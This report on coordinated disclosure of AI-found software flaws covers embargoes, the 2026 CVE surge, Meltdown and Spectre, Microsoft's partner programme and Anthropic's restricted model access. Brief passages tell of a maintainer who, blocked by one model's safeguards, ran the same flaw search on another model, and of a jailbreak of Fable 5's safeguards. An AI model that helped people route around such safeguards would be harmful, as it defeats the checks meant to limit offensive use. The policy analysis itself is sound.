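# Coordinated disclosure of software flaws found by AI: who is told first, who decides, and which countries are left out

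## How software flaws are disclosed, and what changes when AI finds them

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in software privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Until then, only a small group of people know about a weakness in programs that may run in every country in the world. Who belonged to that group used to interest mainly specialists. In 2026 AI systems began finding flaws faster than the people who repair software could deal with them, and the companies behind those systems and some governments now decide who hears first. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House adviser on cyber policy, argues that governments, software makers and emergency responders should handle disclosure jointly, within and between countries (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*).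 Any such effort would have to build on the process that maintainers and security teams already use.

### From discovery to installed patch

In a hypothetical case, three volunteers maintain a free software library that decodes image files, and browsers, phones and hospital scanners all include a copy of it. A researcher notices that the library mishandles certain damaged files in a way that could let an outsider take control of the program reading them. The volunteers are the maintainers, and the researcher is the finder, which can also be a company or an AI system.

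The finder writes to the private address in the project's security policy. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lays out what should happen next in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. The maintainers acknowledge the report within a day or two, then work out whether it describes a real vulnerability, an ordinary bug or intended behaviour. If they never answer, or if the flaw reaches well beyond their project, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders, maintainers and others affected.

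Next the two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. The finder usually has a disclosure window in mind, which is the number of days the maintainers have before the finder publishes. OpenSSF treats that number as negotiable, and most finders will give extra time to maintainers who keep in touch and show progress. During the embargo the maintainers write and test their fix privately. They also ask a numbering authority for a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Many organisations follow the catalogue, so they learn of flaws whose original announcements they missed.

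The maintainers publish the corrected version and an advisory together on release day, ideally a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday with no holiday near. Disclosure ends there, but the hospital's scanner remains vulnerable until its manufacturer puts the new version of the library into its own software and somebody at the hospital installs the update. In the meantime, anyone can read about the flaw.

### Shared components and readable fixes

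Timing is harder because the image library is built into other people's products. If the volunteers tell only one browser maker and it ships a patch, attackers can study the patch and then target phones whose makers haven't been told. Everyone who ships the library therefore needs a fix ready on the same day, which means telling many parties in confidence beforehand. This is called multi-party disclosure.

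Projects in this position keep an early-notice list. OpenSSF suggests warning those on the list between one and thirty working days before publication. It says the list should consist of distributors and service providers that control many users' systems, and should not be a perk for prominent customers. It advises projects without a large ecosystem of vendors not to keep a list, because every added member raises the risk of a leak and adds days to the process. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has complained of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent membership rules under such arrangements.

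A flaw in one component can affect many programs, as a case from October 2026 shows. *Brotli's "harmless" bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet*, from the security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), describes a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library from Google. The flaw came to light through Node.js, a system for running web applications, and within days Python, curl, Envoy and others were found to have the same problem. OpenAI had found and fixed the bug in February, but nobody flagged it as a security issue, so no patch went out to users and the flaw stayed open for eight months. Writing the fix was evidently easier than recognising the security flaw and telling everyone who depends on the code.

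The same-day rule exists because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the lines that changed. OpenSSF warns that attackers can usually do this even without the source code, and that holding back the details of a flaw after release delays them by a few days at most. Sometimes attackers do not wait for the release. When the Apache web server project fixed a serious flaw in 2021, scanning for vulnerable servers began five days after the fix entered the public code and two days before the announcement, according to Duo's *Scanning Activity for Apache Flaw Began Before Public Disclosure*. AI makes studying fixes less work. Google's threat analysts think attackers may now find it easier to have AI analyze patches and advisories than to look for unknown flaws, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported for the news site The Record.

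### The 90-day window and its two assumptions

Embargo lengths vary widely among the policies OpenSSF compares. Embargoes on the distros list, a private mailing list for makers of Linux distributions, should preferably last less than seven days and can last fourteen at most. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, with a few exceptions. Google's application security policy has a 90-day deadline, the longest default OpenSSF found and the one that became customary. Finders insist on some deadline because many suppliers left their users exposed when there was none.

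Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days carries a risk, because an attacker may find it during that time while users don't know it exists. The risk is worth taking if two things are true. The first is that maintainers, working at human speed, need weeks to understand a report, write a patch and test it. The second is that rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a flaw that is still secret, is rare, so the weeks of secrecy do users little harm.

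People still have to fix the flaws, and there are now far more to fix. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity by Anthropic's published estimate. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). These figures don't give a failure rate, because the 90 days had not run out for most of the reports. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks flaws and attacks on them, pointed to a larger backlog of more than 21,000 candidates that had not reached any maintainer because people have to check them first.

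Maintainers who receive these reports give a similar account. In a message titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, and then more than 40 in a single month (quoted in Willison 2026). About three quarters contained something that needed attention, so he could not simply dismiss them. CVE identifiers, which used to arrive in two or three days, were taking three to four weeks.

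The curl project, whose data-transfer tool is built into many products, has dropped the embargo for most of the flaw reports it receives. Since 26 October 2026, it has taken reports of low and medium severity only in public and kept the private channel for high and critical ones (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years were rated below "high". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, hopes that more people will help assess and fix flaws that everyone can see.

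Of the risks in keeping a flaw secret, the one that has grown most is that someone else will find it. If one person with a model can find a flaw, another person with a similar model probably can too, and neither needs to be an expert in the code. The security firm Wiz used AI models to find the first of the PHP flaws of October 2026, and it was not the only firm to report them, as Willison noted. Cases like this don't show how often rediscovery happens, and a flaw that only the strongest restricted models can find will probably stay secret longer than one a free model can find. Still, a finder who promises 90 days of silence can no longer assume that nobody else knows about the flaw, and AI companies have begun to shorten their disclosure windows.

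### The flood of 2026, and AI's share of it

By mid-November 2026, the number of software flaws made public that year was more than double the total for 2025, but trackers differed on whether it had passed 100,000. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records on the afternoon of 13 November. The Register, a technology news site, used that count to report that the total had passed 100,000, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), a survey of names for the surge in flaws, repeated the claim and credited The Register. CVE.ICU, a separate tracker, showed 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025, according to Cornelißen.

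Hardly anyone expected this many disclosures. Computer Weekly reported that FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, forecast close to 60,000 for the year, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 118,000. A later forecast, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, was only slightly higher. Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. If August's pace continued, the year's total would be about 115,000, close to the 118,000 that FIRST had considered unlikely.

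How much of this is due to AI is much less certain. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, who combined his own records with data from a Berkeley research group. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery by July. That would be about 3.5 percent of the half-year's total if every month had been as quiet as January, and less if other months were busier. The Next Web quoted Garrity as calling AI discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But in November his colleague Josh Bressers told The Register that AI-driven searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing".

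The two statements are closer than they look. Garrity's number is a minimum, because it counts only flaws that somebody credited to AI. In an early tally of Anthropic's finds, VulnCheck searched the CVE records for the company's name and got 75 matches. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's own researchers and only one named Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest flaw-finding models. By 9 November, 442 CVEs were credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Such counts miss any flaw that a researcher finds with a model but reports under their own name. Bressers's claim of a majority is an informed estimate with no published count behind it.

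The timing supports the higher figure. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos Preview appeared. But some of the growth in the overall total has other causes. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) lists numbering authorities clearing their backlogs, wider use of GitHub's advisory system and growth in the amount of software. The catalogue also includes entries that are not vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel team assigns a number to almost any bug, because any bug might matter for security, and *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) reports that this made the team the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025. AI is probably responsible for much more than the few percent that anyone can document, but nobody has yet shown whether it is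 responsible for most of the rise.

The number of flaws also does not translate directly into attacks. VulnCheck has evidence that attackers used about 1.4 percent of the year's CVEs. That share has stayed stable, and it was about the same for flaws found by AI. But maintainers and users have to deal with the rest as well, since few can tell in advance which flaws attackers will use.

### Ten minutes: the cohttp case

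Anil Madhavapeddy is a professor of computer science at Cambridge and one of the main maintainers of the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report, through the trading firm Jane Street, of a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. The flaw was of a familiar type that can expose files a server should keep private. The person who reported it had found it with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. In their release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, the maintainers thank Sapphire Livingstone for finding the flaw and helping to fix it.

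In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes what happened next. Before studying the proposed fix in detail, and with only a general idea of the problem, he had his own AI agent examine the affected code. It found several related issues and produced a working attack on his test server in under a minute. After discussion with the reporter, he posted the fix publicly, without drawing attention to it, so that more people could review it. Review would normally take a few days, with a release in a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the post, his website was receiving probes that matched the flaw. He published the corrected version on 22 August.

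Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes no longer provide extra time, because anyone who catches a hint of a flaw can set an agent to find the rest. His own experiment supports the claim that a hint is enough. The ten minutes before the probes came are weaker evidence. Automated scanners try this type of attack on web servers all day, so the timing alone does not prove that somebody had read the fix, although he saw the exact pattern. The fix was also already public by then, so the flaw was no longer under embargo. OpenSSF advises maintainers to develop patches in private because attackers can read public ones, but it concedes that few people can then check the patch and a bad one may slip through. Madhavapeddy went public to get more reviewers. A small project now has to choose between a fix that few have reviewed and one that attackers may read before any user can install it.

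According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, a number Poireault describes as steady, and the share that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. Attackers are getting faster overall, but users still have time to patch most flaws if somebody tells them.

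### Model access and access to findings

AI companies now give some people access to findings and some people access to models, and the cohttp project had only the first. Access to findings meant that its maintainers heard about a flaw found by somebody else's model while the flaw was still secret. Model access is permission to use an AI model able to find flaws. Madhavapeddy first asked Claude Fable to look for related problems, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request because he was not in Glasswing. He then turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which ran the search.

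Others can use the model but are not automatically told what other users find. Anthropic reported that a bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank can also use the model to look for flaws in its own systems, but this access does not by itself entitle it to hear what another member has found in the database or router software it depends on. Somebody has to put the bank on an early-notice list first.

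Defenders can replace an AI model more easily than they can replace information about the flaws it finds. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, who gave an agent built on GPT-4 a set of 15 known flaws. The agent could exploit 87 percent of them when given the CVE description and 7 percent without it. Current models need far less help, but a defender who knows where to look still has a large advantage over one who must search everything. Madhavapeddy could use a competitor's model in place of the one Anthropic denied him. But a hospital or national response team that hasn't been told about a flaw must either find it independently or wait until it is public, when attackers can read about it too.

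## Who was told early before AI: Meltdown, Spectre and Microsoft's partner programme

Companies were choosing whom to tell first about flaws long before AI models could find them. In 2017 Intel and a few other firms had to decide whom to tell about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most of the world's processors. Many people who operated those processors or wrote software for them were not told until the flaws became public. Microsoft's partner programme has given security firms advance details of flaws in Microsoft products since 2008, and in 2025 the company cut back what members in certain countries receive.

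### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

To save time, modern processors predict what a program will need next and do that work in advance. Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in this process that could let one program read another's passwords or encryption keys. Cloud companies were especially exposed because their customers share machines. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) reports that an attack from one virtual machine could read the memory of another on the same computer.

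Jann Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found the flaws and reported them to the processor designers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day embargo would have expired at the end of August. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that Project Zero had consulted the companies working on fixes and extended the embargo to 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report.

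Intel disclosed the flaws in stages. It told Microsoft soon after June, according to a feature in Taipei Times (2018). Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on the Linux kernel, tried to make sure the kernel's maintainers knew by late October. Once the fixes were far enough along, Intel gave computer makers and cloud providers the details they needed to install them, on condition that they kept quiet until 9 January. The Register's *Intel alerted computer makers to chip flaws on Nov 29* (2018) describes a leaked Intel memo to computer makers dated 29 November.

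Two of the companies told early were Chinese: the computer maker Lenovo and Alibaba, China's top seller of cloud services. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Fox Business as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, doesn't give the date either company learned of the flaws, but Lenovo had advice for its customers ready on 3 January. Staff at the US Department of Homeland Security read about the flaws in the news that day. Rob Joyce, then the White House's top cybersecurity official, said the National Security Agency (NSA) had not known either. However, Senator John Thune, who chaired a hearing on the episode in July 2018, said IBM alone had reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

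Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew, because the authorities there routinely monitor such conversations. Alibaba called the idea that it had told the state anything "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its nondisclosure agreement. Researchers told the Journal there was no evidence of misuse. Williams's inference is plausible, but it rests on how Chinese surveillance generally works, and nobody has produced evidence of a specific leak.

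Intel gave two reasons for not telling the US government before the flaws became public. It wrote in its letter that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the news came out first. It also argued that US authorities had no need to know because hackers had not used the flaws (Nellis, 2018, *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*). By the first account, Intel did intend to tell governments, but so late that they got no notice when the news came out six days early.

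CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon, and US-CERT, the government's own response team, also learned of the flaws on 3 January. The late notice hurt US-CERT's early guidance, which linked to an advisory saying that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws. US-CERT later told people to install patches instead. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, told the Journal he did not understand "why CERT would not be your first stop".

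### Small cloud firms and volunteer projects

Joyent had heard nothing in advance. "Other folks had a six-month head start," Cantrill said. "We're scrambling." Soon after the leak, Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced that their cloud customers were largely protected, while DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor, was still testing a fix on 19 January. Early notice gave a commercial advantage to companies that were already the largest in the market.

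The firms left out began to help one another. An executive at Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and they set up a shared chat channel to pass on news of fixes. DigitalOcean, Linode and Vultr also joined early, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Amazon's cloud division, which had known about the flaws for months, joined later. Divio, a small hosting company, switched its customers' sites to read-only mode while it waited for operating system fixes.

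Volunteer operating systems fared worse because they had no purchasing contracts with Intel to bring them to anyone's attention. FreeBSD, a free system in the same broad family as Linux, got a confidential briefing in late December. Writing for its security team, Tetlow (2018), in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, said the late notice had delayed its fixes. Two related systems, OpenBSD and DragonFly, apparently got no notice. According to Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, a DragonFly developer had fixes in place within about 48 hours of the announcement, so the project could have had them almost six months sooner. By then, though, the developer could work from Google's published research. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, said that only "Tier-1 companies" had received advance information, and called this "selective disclosure".

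Intel defended the narrow list, arguing in its letter that telling more technology companies was unlikely to produce fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. The first claim is hard to reconcile with FreeBSD's experience, because FreeBSD has to write its own fix and nobody at Intel, Google or Microsoft was going to write it during the embargo. Intel's argument works better for organisations that could only wait for someone else's patch, such as most hospitals and power companies, though even they might have used a warning to plan for an emergency update.

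### How the secret came out

By the time FreeBSD was told, two outside groups had already found Meltdown independently. Earlier in 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had published a protective change to Linux for a lesser problem. In the autumn they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing hard to get it adopted, sometimes without explaining why. Amazon kept urging every Linux user to accept one patch even after finding that it made certain operations take about 400 percent longer. The Graz team concluded that the companies must be hiding something bigger and confirmed it by experiment on 3 December. A team at the firm Cyberus Technology found Meltdown at about the same time. Both groups told Intel, which replied on 13 December that others had already reported the problem.

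Linux is developed in public, so anyone could see the fixes, although the companies had removed the comments that would have explained them. Over Christmas an AMD engineer wrote to a public mailing list that AMD's chips were not affected, in wording that hinted at the cause. On 2 January The Register's story *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) put these clues together. Google published the next day, six days ahead of schedule, because press reports and speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

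Cook thought the embargo itself had gone fairly well. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018), published by the Linux news site LWN, reports his remarks at a panel in Sydney that month. He said users would have waited months for any fix if the secret had come out in July, but he objected to who was told and when. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the same panel, described an "exclusive club" whose membership rules nobody could work out. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, doubted that the embargo had kept anything from the most capable attackers. He argued that intelligence agencies watch the channels companies use to share such news, and probably learned of the flaws when the insiders did.

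Art Manion of CERT/CC told the Senate that the Meltdown and Spectre disclosure was "reasonably successful" but focused too much on preventing an early leak (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). It caught many organisations by surprise, and some of the fixes caused new problems, partly for lack of time. Intel's updates made some machines unstable, and a Windows update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting. CERT/CC usually tells more people than Intel did and accepts that a few will leak. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had told privately, and of none by the US government's response teams.

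The events of December support Manion. The first months of secrecy gave the largest companies time to build fixes. By early December those fixes were public and two teams had worked out what they were for, so keeping the flaws secret from FreeBSD and the smaller cloud firms for another month protected very little.

Telling governments early is harder, because a company has to decide which ones to tell. Manion noted that governments are both customers and regulators, and that vendors had cited fairness as a reason to tell none of them in advance. Microsoft had a separate programme that gave approved governments five days' notice of its disclosures. Under the planned Meltdown timetable, that notice would have gone out on 4 January, the day after the flaws became public.

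### What Microsoft's partners receive, and when

Intel put its list together for one emergency, whereas Microsoft gives selected companies advance notice of flaws every month. *More Equal than Others* (Bekker, 2008) reported that Microsoft announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) at the Black Hat security conference in August 2008. Microsoft releases most of its patches on a fixed Tuesday each month, but many customers take days or weeks to install them. Antivirus and intrusion-prevention products can block attacks in the meantime if their makers know what to look for. MAPP therefore gives its members technical details before the patches come out, and sometimes proof-of-concept code that demonstrates a flaw.

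To join, a firm must sign a nondisclosure agreement and sell security products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. Products that only detect attacks do not count. The firm must write its own protections, show that it can keep Microsoft's information safe, and disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties. It may not make or sell attack tools, including those used for legitimate security testing. To stay in, members must send Microsoft two reports after each monthly release, one on the quality of Microsoft's information and one on the protections they built. These rules are public, but Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* leaves the final decision to the company's "sole discretion".

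The programme has four tiers, according to Microsoft:

| Tier | Notice before the monthly patches | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms that laws or policies oblige to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such obligation |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced firms with no such obligation that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted firms with no such obligation that test Microsoft's guidance |

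Microsoft's page is inconsistent about where newcomers start. According to one passage, they all start in Entry, but according to another, those without a reporting obligation start in Entry+.

National response teams don't fit any of these tiers, since they rarely sell security products. Microsoft offers them a side programme, MAPP for Responders, which provides a feed of malicious web addresses and data for recognising genuine Microsoft files, but not the same early details. A commercial antivirus company can therefore learn of a Windows flaw five days before the patch, while a response team in this programme learns of it when everyone else does.

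### Three suspected leaks and a rule about countries

Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak by a Chinese member. After investigating the disclosure of confidential programme data in 2012, it found that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a network security company, had broken its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* that it had removed the firm and tightened its controls. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign that it blamed on a Chinese espionage group. This history comes from a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025).

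The third case involved SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents internally. In July 2025 attackers broke into the systems of more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement. Suspicion fell on the partner programme because Microsoft had told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempted attacks on 7 July, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

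A leak would explain that timing, but an attacker could also have found the flaws independently. Microsoft investigated whether a member was responsible but did not publish a finding. Its spokesman, David Cuddy, said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

That same July, Microsoft changed the rules for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China has required this since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. At least a dozen Chinese firms belonged to the programme and had been getting details of flaws at least 24 hours before the patches were released. In August, Cuddy said the firms affected would no longer receive proof-of-concept code and would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches.

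Microsoft's current rules are slightly more generous about timing. Firms in these countries can belong only to the Entry tier, which receives general security information six hours before the monthly release, still without proof-of-concept code. They have lost at least 18 hours of warning and the material most useful for testing a defence. Even with good conduct, they cannot move up to the tier that gets five days' notice.

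Microsoft says it set the limits to comply with local law and protect customers. Cuddy also acknowledged that members could abuse the information. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, called the change "fantastic", because Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government. Cary's argument holds even if nobody leaked the SharePoint flaws. A firm cannot both keep a promise of secrecy to Microsoft and obey a state order to hand over what it knows, and Microsoft has no way to check which it did.

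The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that cybersecurity is a "common challenge" which countries should handle through dialogue and cooperation. A more specific objection is that the rule applies equally to firms Microsoft has never accused of anything. It also leaves those firms' customers, who are Microsoft's customers too, less protected, because six hours and a general description give a security company little to build a defence with. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, said that suspicions about the programme went back years and that Microsoft probably felt pressure to act because of the attention on China's operations in 2025. If so, politics influenced the timing, though the legal conflict already existed.

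Intel could not have used such a rule in 2017. It sells components and depends on computer makers to get fixes to users, so excluding Lenovo would have left Lenovo's customers without fixes. i360Gov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs* reports that witnesses at the 2018 Senate hearing saw no good way to coordinate a major fix while keeping the Chinese government out. Microsoft writes its own patches and can deliver them without any member's help, so it can restrict a member much more easily.

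### Neglect and nationality

Nobody judged FreeBSD or Joyent untrustworthy. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, saw no "malice or nastiness" in the late notice, and by the end of January was already having good conversations with the people responsible for the delay. This kind of neglect is fairly easy to correct, because the company that holds the list can add a name. It tends to affect organisations that are small or buy little from that company, wherever they are based.

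Microsoft knows who the Chinese firms in its programme are and has decided how much to tell them, so they still get six hours' notice, which is more than OpenBSD got in 2018. But they can't move to a tier with more notice while their government's reporting law stands, even with a better security record or a stricter contract. Microsoft's wording doesn't mention China, so a security firm with a clean record in another country could also lose its early notice if that country passed a similar law.

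## Project Glasswing and Daybreak: companies choose who may use their models

Members of Microsoft's partner programme receive descriptions of flaws that somebody else has found. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving vetted people and organisations access to AI models that could search large programs for serious flaws with little human help. Both companies restricted access because attackers could use the same ability.

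### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview. Although the model was trained for general use, it surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

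Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all American. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use. Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA supply cloud services, network equipment and chips. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, JPMorganChase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation is a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

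Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in credits for running the model. After the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to OpenSSF and the related Alpha-Omega project, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Only these donations, which were much smaller than the credits, could pay people to deal with what the model's searches found.

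Partners could run Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the code, and carry out penetration tests, or simulated attacks on their own systems. They were also to share information with one another "to the extent they're able", which left each partner free to decide how much to share.

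Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because it expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the makers of important software to repair it before then. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic calls this "a head start". Some outsiders agreed with the restriction. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, titled his launch-day post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

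### What partners could tell others

At first, partners had to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic was to pass on the lessons. An Anthropic spokesperson later said there had never been a specific Glasswing nondisclosure agreement. Partners had asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic had written it into their contracts, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. A company that has just learned of hundreds of unrepaired flaws in its products has an obvious reason not to want another partner talking about them.

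But the same terms made it hard for a partner to warn anyone outside the programme about a flaw in software they both used. Critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attack, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Quartz (2026) reported that in mid-May Anthropic told partners they could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they followed the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Partners could also share findings with other companies and the press. The spokesperson said Anthropic had adapted the terms as the programme matured, so that key information could be shared "for maximum defensive impact".

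The new terms allowed partners to share warnings without going through Anthropic, which could have become a bottleneck. However, the terms did not require partners to share. About fifty organisations could now decide whom to warn, a decision Anthropic had previously made for all of them.

### The expansion in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. They were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries that the first group had barely covered. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

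Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and it did not list their countries. But the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

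Anthropic chose the members. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company first worked closely for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but doesn't describe how much influence each had. Anthropic didn't publish criteria that an organisation could use to judge whether it qualified. The closest it came was to describe the members it chose, saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic and that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

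If Anthropic used that figure to choose members, the programme favours companies that sell software around the world. A national electricity supplier in a country of ten million people would fall far below the figure, even though its complete failure would be disastrous for that country. The figure applied to "most" members and was not a minimum, so some smaller organisations may have joined. Anthropic also said it intended to greatly extend the programme's geographical reach, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

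There was no application procedure, so organisations had to lobby Anthropic privately for access. They had been doing so for two months when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) on 9 June. Some governments also asked for access and had to wait.

### When Washington changed the list

On 9 June Anthropic also announced two new models. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, while the public would get Fable 5, a version that blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to a weaker model. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend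 access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and it said the government's action did not meet that standard.

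Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations named in an annex to a letter. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let those organisations' foreign employees use the model. About 100 organisations regained access this way, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with officials on giving international partners access to Mythos.

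The order did not cover older models, so foreign members presumably kept Mythos Preview. But ten days after Anthropic had admitted organisations from more than 15 countries, they lost access to the newest model because of their nationality. They had done nothing to cause this, and Anthropic could not prevent it. A hospital group or telephone company abroad that plans its security work around an American model has to allow for losing access in the same way.

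### Results without the model

In August Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's capabilities to organisations outside Glasswing. The company reasoned that direct access poses the greatest danger because a user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A user who receives only a finished product, such as a proposed patch, has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes two uses of this idea.

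Anthropic's Enterprise customers could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. They would get a list of suspected flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic was also working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products. A small hospital that buys such a product could benefit from the model without applying for access, though it would still not hear early about flaws in other companies' software.

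### Three tiers since October

Anthropic had also been running the Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing since April. The program gave vetted security professionals reduced safeguards on the company's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. One researcher, writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the program the same afternoon.

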